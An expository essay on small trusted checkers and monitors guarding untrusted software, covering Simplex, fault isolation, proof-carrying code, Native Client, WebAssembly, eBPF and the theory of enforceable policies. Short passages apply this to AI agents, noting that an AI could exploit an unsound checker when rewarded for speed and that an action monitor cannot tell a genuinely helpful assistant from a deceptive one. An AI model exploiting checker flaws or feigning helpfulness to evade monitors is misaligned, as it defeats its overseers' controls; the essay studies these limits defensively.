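During the next 0.1 seconds, the car would travel 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres and reach 20.2 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 20.2² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40.8 metres. The decision module therefore allows the request only if the obstacle is at least 42.8 metres away.

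If the obstacle is 50 metres away and the untrusted component keeps commanding the same acceleration, the module allows it for three periods. By then the car is 43.9 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20.6 m/s. Accelerating for a fourth period and then braking would require 45.3 metres, so the module rejects the command and the fallback brakes. The car stops about 1.5 metres short.

The fallback only has to prevent a crash until the untrusted component, which does the driving, can safely take over again. It can therefore brake hard, even though this is uncomfortable for passengers and doesn't get the car to its destination.

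A better fallback is still useful because it enlarges the recoverable set. If the brakes could slow the car at only 4 m/s², the module would need 53 metres before it allowed the same acceleration. The car would be just as safe, but the untrusted component would have less freedom and the fallback would run more often.

### Reliability, complexity and effort

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that diversity makes software more robust. The lecture slides from the University of Illinois set out the model behind the argument. It has three assumptions: complex software is harder to make reliable, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every project has a limited budget. One formula that fits the first two is

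R = e^(−kCt/E).

R is the chance that a program runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort that went into it, and k is a constant. Halving the failure rate takes twice the effort, so each further improvement requires more effort than the last.

A later version of the slides gives the example of a program that runs for ten years on average before it fails. The formula gives it a 90.5 per cent chance of running for one year without failing. If the same effort is split equally among three versions that vote by majority, each version's chance falls to 74.1 per cent. Even if the versions fail independently, the majority vote has only an 83.3 per cent chance of getting through the year.

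Now suppose the developers divide the budget equally between the original program and a backup a tenth as complex. The original program's chance of working all year falls to 81.9 per cent, but the backup's is 98.0 per cent. The chance that at least one of them works all year is 99.6 per cent.

That last figure assumes that the two fail independently and that the switch between them is perfect. It also counts the system as working when only the backup works, which makes sense for safety but not for performance. The case against voting also depends on the length of the run, because the same formula favours three independent versions over one for runs shorter than about five months. However, Knight and Leveson's experiment gives good reason to doubt that versions fail independently. The simple backup does better than either over short runs as well.

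The formula is only one of many that fit the assumptions, so its percentages are illustrative, not predictive. It is more useful as a guide for designers. It implies that halving the core's complexity improves its reliability as much as doubling the effort put into it. A project with a fixed budget should therefore keep the core small and focus verification on it, since a bug in the untrusted component mainly affects performance.

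### Semiconductors and the Boeing 777

*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated Simplex on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard semiconductor manufacturing process that uses an electrically charged gas to deposit thin films on a wafer. The application is close to the original purpose of Simplex, because manufacturers keep adjusting such processes and lose money whenever they stop one.

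Sha cites the Boeing 777's flight controls as an example of the same principle in service. The aircraft has a sophisticated normal controller, which Boeing developed for it, and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller performs better over a wide range of conditions, but under Sha's principle it should keep the aircraft within the region where the secondary controller could fly it stably.

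Sha calls the 777's secondary controller simple because it has low "residual complexity", meaning how much of its behaviour engineers still have to check. A fully verified program that can be reused unchanged has none. The secondary controller is based on the 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years and which engineers understood well. That record is strong evidence but not proof, and most of it came from a different aircraft. The 777 therefore follows the Simplex design with a fallback that engineers trust mainly because of its record.

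### Conditions for the guarantee

The untrusted component must not be able to damage the core. In Simplex, the core handles all communication between the untrusted component and the rest of the system, and separate memory areas stop a programming error from spreading. For the single-computer pendulum, Sha and colleagues claimed protection only against bugs in the application software. Someone with full administrator rights on that computer could overwrite the fallback. They reported that their three-computer version withstood even a malicious user with those rights on one machine, because the other two could take control away from that machine. The protection fails if the same user, or the untrusted component, gains control of two machines.

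The fallback also has to act in time. In the car example, each missed check adds nearly 3 metres to the distance the car needs. A faulty controller can delay checks by using more processor time than expected. Simplex can either count the processor time the controller uses or give the core higher priority. The scheduling method behind Simplex gives priority to tasks that run more often. It guarantees that every task meets its deadline if the total load is low enough, which for two independent tasks means at most about 83 per cent of the processor's time. The guarantee depends on knowing the longest time each task can take, which is another reason to keep the core simple.

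The model of the plant has to be accurate. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s². The decision module, still using 5 m/s², allows the car to accelerate with an obstacle 43 metres ahead. The car needs 70 metres in total to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 12.7 m/s, even though every part of the software worked as designed. Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out that the original ellipsoid method also leaves out disturbances such as gusts of wind. A strong enough gust could push the plant out of the ellipsoid while the fallback is in control.

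In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) tried to relax this condition. In their pendulum example, damage to the cart's wheels increases friction, so the original recoverable set may no longer be valid. They added a verified monitor that estimates how far the plant's behaviour has departed from the model. If this exceeds a threshold, a fallback designed for such changes takes over. The designers must still know in advance how large the changes can be, and Wang and colleagues assume that the sensors and motors keep working.

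Finally, the core depends on measurements of the plant's state. If the car's distance reading could be wrong by 1 metre and its speed reading by 0.5 m/s, the module has to allow for the worst case, which raises the required distance from 42.8 to 45.9 metres. Larger errors can leave very few conditions in which the untrusted component can operate.

Crenshaw ran into this problem on a testbed at Illinois, where a camera tracked model cars that sometimes collided. A Simplex design for the vision system raised the share of correct reports to at least 99 per cent in trials. It also attached a confidence estimate to each location, so that other parts of the system could stop a car whose position was uncertain. Stopping is a good fallback for a model car because it doesn't require knowing exactly where the car is. An aircraft has no equivalent fallback, so its core depends much more on its sensors.

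## Small checkers for untrusted code since the 1990s

A Simplex core has to measure the plant, so it depends on accurate sensors. A core that checks a program before running it needs no sensors, because it can read the whole program. Operating systems and web browsers use such admission checks to run code from authors they have no reason to trust. The untrusted component is the program, and often also the compiler that produced it. The trusted core is the checker and any services the program can call.

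### Masking addresses

Many applications let other companies add modules. In the early 1990s, a faulty module for the Quark Xpress publishing program could corrupt Quark's data, and customers couldn't tell whose bug it was. Hardware can isolate a module by giving it a separate address space, which is a private set of memory addresses. But a call between address spaces typically took hundreds of times as long as an ordinary call.

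*Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) describes a way to run an untrusted module in the same address space as the application. The method changes the module's machine code so that the module can write and jump only within its own areas of memory, called segments.

Suppose addresses have eight hexadecimal digits, and the module's data segment contains every address that begins with 3A. Before each store (an instruction that writes to memory) whose address isn't known in advance, the compiler inserts two instructions:

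1. Set the first two digits of the address to 00.
2. Set them to 3A.

A store to 3A001234 goes ahead unchanged. A store to 7F001234, which belongs to the application, goes to 3A001234 instead. The module can damage its own data but not the application's. A longer, four-instruction version stops the module at the bad store, which helps programmers find the bug.

Without further protection, a module could bypass the two instructions by jumping directly to the store, because programs compute some jump targets while they run, for example when a function returns to its caller. Wahbe and colleagues made such jumps harmless by reserving a register, a small storage slot in the processor, for the masked address. Only the inserted instructions may change this register, so it already holds an address beginning with 3A whenever the module jumps. If the module jumps straight to the store, it writes to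 an old address in its own segment. If it jumps to the second inserted instruction, the digits are set to 3A again, which changes nothing.

Jumps get the same treatment, with a separate segment for code so that the module can't overwrite its own instructions. When the application loads a module, a verifier finds every instruction that changes a reserved register and checks that the register holds a valid address again before the program uses it. The verifier rejects the module if it can't confirm this, so a compiler bug can cause a module to be rejected but can't let it escape its segments.

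Wahbe and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 4.3 per cent on each of two kinds of computer. Masking reads as well as writes raised it to 21.8 per cent on one and 17.6 per cent on the other. Without read masking, a module can read everything in the application's memory, so the method protects against corruption but not against spying. They also tested the POSTGRES database with user-written polygon functions. Fault isolation added between 1.7 and 5.7 per cent to the running time of four queries, compared with an estimated 19 to 39 per cent for separate address spaces.

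### Code that comes with a proof

Masking checks every doubtful address each time the program uses it. In *proof-carrying code*, the program's author instead supplies a proof that the program never uses a bad address, and the host (the system that will run the program) checks the proof once.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, give the example of a table inside an operating system's kernel, the part that has access to all memory. Each entry has a tag at address a and a data word at address a + 8. A user's program may read both, but may write the data word only if the tag isn't zero. The kernel publishes this as a formal rule:

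readable(a) and readable(a + 8) and (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(a + 8)).

The user's program reads the data word, adds one to it, reads the tag, and writes the new value back if the tag isn't zero. The kernel works backwards from the last instruction to compute what must be true for every step to be allowed. The write requires writable(a + 8). The test before it weakens that to "tag ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(a + 8)". The two reads add readable(a) and readable(a + 8). The program's author has to prove that the published rule implies all of this, which is easy because the conditions are the same. Without the test, the program would require writable(a + 8) even when the tag is zero. That doesn't follow from the rule, so no valid proof would exist.

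The kernel uses the code it receives to compute the statement that must be proved, then checks that the proof establishes it. An attacker who alters the code usually changes this statement, so the old proof fails the check. If the proof still passes, the altered code is also safe.

Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that choose which network messages an application receives. Their proof checker was about five pages of C. Each of the four filters, with its proof, was 385 to 1,024 bytes long, and the kernel took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds to check it. The filters then ran with no run-time checks, about 25 per cent faster than filters with masked addresses. For one filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking after 28,000 packets, or about half a minute of traffic on their network.

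Producing the proofs is difficult. Necula and Lee's theorem prover took 5 to 10 seconds for a filter and sometimes got stuck until a programmer supplied a fact about arithmetic. Loops are harder because someone has to find an invariant for each one. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula doubted that this method would scale to programs of realistic size and thought it more promising to have compilers generate the proof along with the code. But the code's author does this work and can use any tool, even a slow or unreliable one, because the checker rejects wrong proofs.

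The host still has to trust the published rule, the program that computes the required statement, and the proof checker. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* reduces this core to under 2,700 lines of code, compared with 36,000 in an earlier proof-carrying system for Java and 50,000 to 200,000 in ordinary Java virtual machines. The first browsers that ran Java averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, an ordinary Java virtual machine would have between 17 and 67 such bugs, and the small core would have about one.

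### Native Client and RockSalt

Google wanted web pages to run machine code at nearly full speed on x86 processors, the kind in most desktop computers. x86 instructions vary in length, which makes programs harder to check because a program can jump into the middle of an instruction. The processor then treats the remaining bytes as a different instruction, which a checker reading from the beginning would have missed.

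*Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) solved this with an alignment rule. It divides the program into 32-byte blocks, and no instruction may cross from one block into the next. Every computed jump must be a pair of instructions in the same block. The first rounds the target down to a multiple of 32, so that 1,000 becomes 992, and the second jumps there.

These rules guarantee that the program can reach only instructions that the checker, called the validator, has examined. A program can get from one instruction to another in three ways:

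- It continues to the next instruction, which the validator has read.
- It jumps to a fixed address, and the validator has confirmed that an instruction it read begins there.
- It makes a computed jump to a multiple of 32, where an instruction always begins because none crosses a block boundary.

The program can't skip the rounding either. A computed jump always lands at the start of a block, and a block never starts with the second half of a pair. The validator also rejects any fixed jump to the second half.

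The validator rejects any program that contains direct calls to the operating system or instructions that change the processor's memory limits. The hardware enforces those limits, so most reads and writes need no masking. The code is read-only once loaded, so the program cannot modify itself. A new version has to pass the validator like any other program.

The validator has fewer than 600 C statements and checks about 30 megabytes per second. Programs ran about 5 per cent slower on average and 13 per cent slower at worst, and one benchmark's code grew by more than half. As the 2010 journal version of *Native Client* points out, nobody has to trust the compiler, so developers can use any compiler that follows the validator's rules.

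Native Client's validator had only 600 statements, but Google still found critical defects in it by testing it with randomly altered programs. Google then invited the public to attack the system, and more than 600 people took part. According to Google's *Native Client Security Contest* (2009), the winning team reported 12 valid issues, including flaws in the validator, but nobody found a fundamental flaw in the design.

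*RockSalt* (Morrisett, Tan and colleagues, 2012) presented a new checker for the same rules, proved correct in the proof assistant Coq. The checker sorts instructions into harmless ones, fixed jumps, masked jumps and everything else, which it rejects. It recognises them with tables that Coq generated from a description of the instruction set. The checker is about 80 lines in Coq and under 100 in C. It checked a program of about 200,000 lines in 0.24 seconds, while Google's validator took 0.90 seconds. The size comparison slightly favours RockSalt because Google's validator also handled floating-point instructions.

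The proof took 10,000 lines and relies on a model of the processor. Morrisett and colleagues tested the model against real processors on more than 10 million executed instructions. Those tests missed one wrong bit in a form of the "move" instruction because compilers almost never produce that form. The team found the error only when they tried and failed to prove that no sequence of bytes could stand for two different instructions.

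The proof doesn't cover the C version of the checker that the team expected people to use, because they translated it from Coq by hand. The model also leaves out interrupts and programs with several threads.

Google was also developing a table-driven validator. In *validator_ragel* (2012), the Google engineer pasko-google added it to Chrome alongside the old one. The plan was to run both for a while but act only on the old validator's result, much as Simplex tries out a new controller before giving it control.

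### WebAssembly

Native Client worked well only in Chrome. Google announced that it would move to WebAssembly, which Firefox already supported and Microsoft and Apple were testing in their browsers (Chromium Blog, 2017). WebAssembly is a simple instruction set that does not belong to any real processor. The browser checks a WebAssembly program and then compiles it to machine code.

WebAssembly instructions take their inputs from a stack, and the type checker works out the type of every value on it. An instruction that adds two integers passes only if the top two values are certain to be integers. A branch can only go to the end of an enclosing block or the start of an enclosing loop, so a program can't jump into the middle of an instruction or past a check. To call a function chosen at run time, the program gives the function's position in a table, and the browser confirms that the function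 there has the expected type.

A WebAssembly program's memory is a single array that starts at address zero. If the array has 65,536 bytes and the program tries to read four bytes at address 65,534, the program stops. The sandboxing that Wahbe and colleagues designed would redirect the access instead. WebAssembly doesn't prevent a bug in the program from overwriting other data in the same array, though.

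In 2018 Conrad Watt, then at the University of Cambridge, published a machine-checked proof that WebAssembly's type system is sound. Work on the proof exposed several errors in the official specification, which its designers then corrected.

That theorem is about WebAssembly, but the processor runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. The compiler has to insert every bounds check in the right place, and compiler bugs have broken the isolation in practice. Unlike Native Client, WebAssembly therefore relies on a correct compiler for its safety. VeriWasm, which Evan Johnson and colleagues presented in 2021, removes much of that reliance by checking that the finished machine code stays within its memory. The cloud company Fastly, which runs its customers' WebAssembly programs on shared servers, deployed it.

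### The eBPF verifier in Linux

The packet filters that Necula and Lee wanted to speed up ran in an interpreter called BPF. Its admission check took a few microseconds and confirmed only that every instruction was valid and that every branch went forward and stayed inside the program, which guaranteed that the filter would finish. The interpreter checked memory accesses while the filter ran.

In 2014 Linux introduced a successor, eBPF, which can compile programs to machine code and run them inside the kernel. Companies now use it for networking, security and performance monitoring. Most of the memory checks moved from the interpreter to a verifier that examines the program before it runs.

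The verifier goes through the program one path at a time. It records whether each register holds a number or a pointer. For a pointer, it also records what the pointer points to. For a number, it records the smallest and largest possible values and which bits are certain. Suppose a program reads one byte from a packet and uses it as a position in a 16-byte table. The byte could be anything from 0 to 255, so the verifier rejects the program. If the programmer adds a check that the byte is less than 16, the verifier narrows the range to 0–15 on the path where the check passes and accepts the access there.

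Following every path can take too long, since 20 independent branches in a row produce about a million paths. So the verifier stops following a path when it reaches a state already covered by one it has found safe. The rule for deciding what counts as covered can also contain mistakes.

The verifier grew because its users wanted to do more. The original limit of 4,096 instructions became too small, so in 2019 Linux raised it to a million verified instructions for privileged users' programs. Linux also began to accept loops that the verifier could prove would end. Function calls, new kinds of pointer and new kernel services each needed more rules. The verifier's main source file now has more than 20,000 lines, and this code runs inside the kernel it is meant to protect.

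Several serious bugs have come from the eBPF verifier miscalculating the range of values a number can take. If it calculates that a number must be zero when it can be larger, it accepts an access that reaches into the kernel's memory. Such bugs have allowed ordinary users to take control of a machine, and Linux distributions now generally let only privileged users load eBPF programs.

Researchers have tried three ways to make the verifier more trustworthy. One was to write a separate verifier, PREVAIL, which Elazar Gershuni and colleagues published in 2019 and based on an established theory of program analysis. PREVAIL merges paths through the program where they meet instead of following each one, and it tracks relations between registers, such as "x is at most y + 8". Microsoft uses it in eBPF for Windows.

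Agni, by Harishankar Vishwanathan and colleagues (2023), checks the existing Linux verifier. It translates the C code that calculates ranges into logical formulas and uses an automatic solver to determine whether a real value could ever fall outside the calculated range. Across 16 versions of the verifier, it found new bugs in older ones and proved the range calculation sound in the latest. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the verifier, such as the rule for abandoning paths.

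The third approach brings back proof-carrying code. *Prove It to the Kernel* (2025), by Hao Sun and Zhendong Su, addresses safe programs that the verifier rejects because it estimates the ranges of their values too loosely. When the verifier can't show that a program is safe, a separate tool outside the kernel searches for a proof that a tighter range is correct, and the kernel checks the proof. Developers can then improve the complicated search without adding to the trusted core.

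| System | Property enforced | What the host trusts | Size of checker | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault isolation | Writes and jumps stay in the module's segments | Load-time verifier, code that handles system calls | No line count given | Reads are unprotected unless masked too |
| Proof-carrying code | Whatever rule the host publishes | The rule, statement generator, proof checker | About five pages of C for the proof checker | None reported in the packet-filter trial |
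| Native Client | Memory limits, no unexamined instructions | Validator, runtime services, processor | Under 600 C statements | Validator flaws found in testing and in the 2009 contest |
| RockSalt | Same as Native Client | Processor model, hand-written C, runtime services | Under 100 lines of C, plus tables | None reported, but no floating point |
| WebAssembly | Type safety, accesses within bounds | Type checker, and the compiler unless VeriWasm checks its output | Small type checker, much larger compiler | Compiler bugs that broke isolation |
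| eBPF in Linux | Memory safety, termination | Verifier, compiler, kernel services | Over 20,000 lines | Wrong ranges that exposed kernel memory |

### What the checks leave out

A program can pass all these checks and give wrong answers. For example, a memory-safe packet filter can still select the wrong packets.

Untrusted code can also misuse the permissions it has. Yee and colleagues describe a photo application whose untrusted image library can ask a trusted service to store files. The validator can't distinguish a sensible request from a harmful one, so the storage service has to limit how much disk space the library uses and which folder it can reach. Every such service is a small reference monitor and belongs to the trusted core.

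Most of the checks also guarantee little about how long the code runs. A module with masked addresses can loop forever, so Wahbe and colleagues rely on a timer to stop it, as Sha's sorting wrapper does.

Side channels are harder to deal with because they depend on details that the models deliberately omit. Necula and Lee left the processor's cache and timing out of their model because a complete description would have been too complex to trust. However, a program can learn about another program's data by timing its own memory accesses. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, showed that this danger was serious. Modern processors predict the result of a test and start running the next instructions before the test finishes. If the prediction is wrong, they undo the results but leave traces in the cache. A program can therefore briefly run past a bounds check that, in the model, always stops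 it. Proofs about the model remain valid, but they don't cover everything the processor does.

Processors can also have defects. While testing Native Client, Google's engineers found that some unusual instruction encodings could freeze a machine until someone switched it off and on again. They changed the validator to accept only encodings known to be useful, and the problem didn't recur.

### Code from any author

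A checker is sound if every run of every program it accepts has the stated property. As with Sha's sort, it doesn't matter who or what wrote the program, even if the writer was an AI system far more capable than the people who wrote the checker. An AI agent that writes its own tools can also work this way, for example if the type checker of the proof assistant Lean must accept each tool before it runs.

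A strict checker is also less of a burden when the code is generated automatically. Human programmers often complain when the eBPF verifier rejects a safe program, because they have to rewrite it until it passes. A code generator can easily produce another version, and it can search for hours for a proof that the host checks in milliseconds. A small checker that rejects many harmless programs therefore becomes a more practical alternative to a large one that accepts nearly all of them.

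If the checker is unsound, however, the author's ability matters a great deal. The Native Client validator had flaws that skilled attackers found within a few months, and an AI system could submit far more programs than they did. It might even find a flaw without looking for one, if it was rewarded for writing faster programs and some of those were programs the checker wrongly accepted.

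## Which properties a monitor can enforce

The checkers in WebAssembly and Linux have to predict everything a program might do, so they reject some harmless programs. A runtime monitor watches the program run and can wait to intervene until the program is about to do something forbidden. But the monitor can use only what has happened in the run so far, which isn't enough to enforce some requirements.

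### Safety and liveness

Leslie Lamport introduced the terms safety and liveness in 1977 and later defined safety formally. Alpern and Schneider added a definition of liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a run as an endless sequence of states, in which the last state repeats forever if the program finishes. A property is the set of runs that meet some requirement.

Let σ be a run, and let σᵢ be its first i states. P is a safety property if

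for every run σ outside P, there is an i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β,

where σᵢβ is the run that begins with σᵢ and continues with β. In other words, every violation has a moment after which nothing can repair it. If an account must never be overdrawn and its balance is −5 on Tuesday, a deposit on Wednesday comes too late.

P is a liveness property if

for every finite sequence α, there is a β such that αβ is in P.

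A run can still satisfy a liveness property no matter what has happened so far. For example, "the job eventually finishes" is a liveness property because a job that has been running for a thousand years might still finish tomorrow.

A safety property need not involve danger. "First come, first served" is a safety property because nobody can undo serving a customer out of turn, though a shop can also satisfy it by serving no one.

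Invariants are the simplest safety properties, since a monitor can check them one state at a time. Others also depend on earlier states. Computer Things, a programming newsletter, gives the example of a clock never running backwards, which a monitor can check only by comparing successive states.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. In Sha's sorting example, "finish with the right list" means never finishing with a wrong list (safety) and finishing at some point (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The proof divides any property P as follows:

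- S contains every run that always stays repairable, meaning that each finite beginning of it has some continuation in P.
- L contains every run in P, and every run that becomes irreparable at some point.

S is a safety property because every run outside S has an irreparable beginning, meaning one that no continuation can bring back into P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If a beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, the beginning is irreparable, so all its continuations are in L. A run in both S and L must be in P, because L contains only runs in P and runs with an irreparable beginning, and no run in S has an irreparable beginning.

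A monitor can watch for violations of S, but nothing it observes can ever show that L has failed.

### Watching and halting

Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt the program before a bad one. Reference monitors and firewalls work in roughly this way.

The proof starts from the fact that the monitor observes a single run, so each run must pass or fail on its own. If a run is unacceptable now, the monitor must reject it even if one more step would make it acceptable, because the program might stop before taking that step. The monitor must also reject every bad run after a finite number of steps, or it would never halt that run. So every bad run has a finite beginning that the monitor rejects, and every continuation of that beginning is also bad, which is the definition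 of a safety property.

Schneider describes these monitors as *security automata*. An automaton has a set of states and rules for moving between them, and it halts the program if no rule covers the program's next step. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. If the file is secret, the automaton looks like this:

| State of the automaton | Program reads the secret file | Program sends a message | Program does anything else |
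|---|---|---|---|
| Not read (start) | Allow, and move to "Read" | Allow | Allow |
| Read | Allow | Halt the program | Allow |

Suppose the program sends a message, reads the file, does a calculation and tries to send another message. The automaton allows the first message, moves to "Read" when the program reads the file, and halts the program just before the second message.

This automaton has to remember only whether the program has read the file. Some safety properties would need unlimited memory, such as the property that a number always equals the sum of all its earlier values. Schneider saw no reason to expect practical security rules to need unlimited memory.

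The rule applies only to actions covered by its definition of "sends a message". Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them deeply hidden. For example, a program could write to a folder that another program uploads every night. The monitored program must also be unable to change the automaton's state, as with Anderson's reference monitor.

Halting a program earlier than necessary never violates a safety property of this kind. A core can therefore enforce a stricter rule than its designers need, if the stricter rule is easier to check. It can also run several monitors together, so that the program has to obey all of them. The strictest possible rule is safe but useless, because it halts every program immediately.

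### Editing and rewriting

Simplex replaces a refused command with one from the fallback instead of halting the program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can suppress an action without stopping the program, or insert an action of their own. It proves that these monitors can enforce some properties that are not safety properties.

A program that moves money between accounts might be required to eventually follow every withdrawal with a matching deposit. This is a liveness property, since the deposit could always come later. A monitor that can only halt the program must either stop it before it withdraws money, which prevents any transfer, or allow the withdrawal and risk the program crashing before the deposit.

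An edit automaton can hold the withdrawal back and let the program continue as if it had happened. The automaton carries out both transactions when the program attempts the deposit, and neither if the program never does. But this works only if the program can continue without the real withdrawal. If its next step depends on a confirmation from another bank, the automaton has to generate a false one.

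*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares admission checks, monitors and program rewriting. One of its examples is a rule that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. No admission check can decide for every program whether it will ever do so, because such a check would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A monitor can enforce the rule by stopping the program when it is about to write there.

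An admission check can decide whether a program always finishes within 100 steps by trying every input of 100 symbols, since the program can't read more than that in that time. There are 2¹⁰⁰ binary inputs of that length, or about 10³⁰, so a decidable property can still be infeasible to check this way.

Rewriting a program before it runs can enforce rules that no monitor can. Suppose a folder contains a file whose existence is secret, and every program must behave exactly as it would if the file didn't exist. To detect a violation, a monitor would have to work out whether the program behaves the same with and without the file, which no algorithm can do for every program. A rewriter can change the program so that the secret file is always left out when it lists the folder's contents. This prevents the program from reacting to the file, without determining whether it would have, and changes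 nothing if the program would have ignored the file anyway. Address masking in software fault isolation similarly prevents bad writes without predicting whether the program would attempt one.

Hamlen and colleagues also showed that Schneider's conditions are not sufficient. A monitor that can only halt programs can't enforce the rule "never halt", although that rule is a safety property. A monitor may also detect a violation too late. For example, a program might declare that it has finished with a resource, and a service that cannot take the resource back might give it to a second program. If the first program uses the resource again, the monitor detects the false declaration only after both programs have the resource.

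*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe. A monitor can only observe events such as the passing of time or a gust of wind. If such an event can turn an acceptable run into a violation, no monitor can enforce the requirement exactly as written.

No monitor can enforce "never crash" once a car is too close to a wall. Simplex avoids this problem by replacing "never crash" with a stricter rule about commands, which the core controls.

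### Why secrecy takes more than one run

Suppose a program can read a secret key, the key's first bit is 1, and the program prints 1. Nobody can tell from this run alone whether the program has leaked anything. It has revealed nothing if it would have printed 1 whatever the key was, but it has revealed the first bit if it would have printed 0 for any key beginning with 0.

Requirements like this are *hyperproperties*, meaning that whether a system meets them depends on the whole set of its possible runs. According to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025), Clarkson and Schneider coined the term in 2008, and it also covers requirements about knowledge and robustness. One strict form of secrecy requires any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs, even if their secret keys differ, so showing a violation requires comparing two runs.

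Hyperproperties also differ from safety properties in that removing some of a program's possible runs can make the program leak. Schneider points out that the set of all conceivable runs reveals nothing, because every output occurs with every secret, but a smaller set may contain only runs in which the output matches the secret.

A monitor can cause a leak by halting a program. Suppose the program reads the key from the file and then tries to send a message only if the key's first bit is 1. The automaton that forbids messages once the program has read the file halts the program if the bit is 1 and lets it continue otherwise. Anyone who can see whether the program is still running learns the first bit, although the program never sent a message.

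One remedy is to run a second copy of the program with a dummy key and release only that copy's output. The output can't depend on the real key, because the copy never had it. This roughly doubles the computation, and it doesn't work for tasks that need the real key, such as signing a document.

### Five requirements

A requirement that a monitor can't enforce exactly may still have a *conservative substitute*, a stricter rule that a core can enforce. The substitute rules out every violation of the original requirement, but also some acceptable behaviour. The table applies this idea to five possible requirements for an AI agent or another program.

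| Requirement | Kind | Can a monitor enforce it? | Conservative substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exceed the budget | Safety | Yes, if it must approve every charge | Count each request at its highest possible price |
| Answer within five seconds | Safety, but depends on the clock | Not by halting | Switch to a fast fallback before time runs out |
| Eventually finish | Liveness | No | A deadline, and a fallback that always finishes |
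| Do not leak the key | Hyperproperty | Not exactly | Never let the program read the key |
| Pursue the user's interests | Unclear until someone defines it | No | None, only limits on particular actions |

Suppose the budget is $100, the program has spent $92, and its next request will cost between $2 and $10. The monitor has to refuse the request because the total could reach $102, even though the actual cost might well have fit the budget. Charges that build up over time need a reserve. If the program rents a server for $3 an hour and the server can take two hours to shut down, the monitor must reserve $6 and start the shutdown before the program spends it.

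The five-second limit is a safety property, because there is a definite moment when an answer becomes late. But a monitor can't enforce it by halting the program, because the clock keeps running and a halted program never answers. Schneider notes that a monitor could enforce a similar limit counted in program steps, because a halted program takes no more steps. The user would still get no answer. If a fallback can always answer within 0.4 seconds and the switch takes 0.1 seconds, the core can wait until 4.5 seconds and then take over. The user then gets an answer in time, but misses any better answer the program would have given at 4.7 seconds.

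A deadline turns "eventually finish" into "finish within an hour". The new requirement is a safety property and implies the old one, but enforcing it can stop jobs that would have finished. Suppose that out of 100 jobs, 95 finish within an hour, four need up to ten hours, and one never finishes. A one-hour deadline stops the four slow jobs as well as the endless one. A ten-hour deadline lets all four finish, but the endless job then wastes ten hours instead of one. Someone has to choose the deadline, and without a known upper limit on how long the jobs that finish can take, no choice is certain to let them all finish. Stopping a job also doesn't produce a result, so Sha's sort needs BubbleSort as well as a timer.

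The rule against sending messages after reading the key also blocks harmless messages, and it can still leak a bit of information when the monitor halts the program. Keeping the key in a separate trusted service that signs documents for the program is usually better. The program then receives signatures but never the key, so secrecy depends on the service and the signature scheme. Searching outgoing messages for the key would miss some leaks, because the program could reverse the key or send it one digit at a time.

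"Pursue the user's interests" is much harder to enforce. If it means that the user is eventually better off, it is a liveness property, and a bad year doesn't violate it. If it means that the system has the right goals, its actions so far may not show whether it does. A monitor that sees only actions has to treat an assistant built to help the same as one that helps only until it gets access to the user's bank account, as long as the two act identically. Designers can forbid particular harms, such as large payments without approval, but such rules are hard to write for an open-ended world, and an assistant could obey all of them and still give consistently bad advice.

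There is also a more general reason why monitoring can't supply good goals. A monitor that enforces a rule by halting must be able to halt a program before its first step, so doing nothing has to satisfy the rule, even though it rarely helps the user. A fallback can guarantee more, such as a sorted list or a stopped car, but only because its designers built that behaviour into it. The core can limit what the untrusted component does in pursuit of its goals, but it leaves those goals unchanged.

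## Replacing code while it runs

Simplex can replace a controller in the middle of a run because each controller is a separate process that learns the plant's state from sensors. Most programs are harder to upgrade, because the new version needs the data that the old one has built up in memory. *Dynamic software updating* changes a program's code and keeps that data, so the program never has to stop and restart. Stoyle, Hicks and colleagues (2005), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, mention air-traffic control and financial transactions among the services that need it. An update has four steps:

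1. Wait until the program reaches a point where the change is safe.
2. Convert the data in memory to the form the new code expects.
3. Redirect calls from the old functions to the new ones.
4. Let the program continue.

The first step is difficult because some functions are usually partway through running when the update arrives. The program tracks these unfinished calls in a list called the stack. In many systems, a function on the stack finishes in its old version, and only later calls to it run the new one.

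### An account that gains a field

Suppose a bank's program stores each account's balance and a list of pending card payments that shops have not yet collected. The program's invariant is that the balance always covers the pending payments. Before each withdrawal, the program adds up the list to calculate how much the customer can take out.

A new version saves time by storing the balance minus the pending payments in an extra field, "available". The new invariant is that "available" equals this difference and is never negative. The new code allows a withdrawal only if "available" covers it, then reduces both the balance and "available" in a single step. In this example, engineers have proved that the new code preserves the new invariant.

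One account has a balance of $100 and a pending payment of $30, so "available" should be $70. A programmer writes a conversion that copies the balance into the new field, which gives $100. The mistake is easy to miss in testing because the result is right for every account with no pending payments. The customer then withdraws $90, and only $10 is left to cover the $30 payment.

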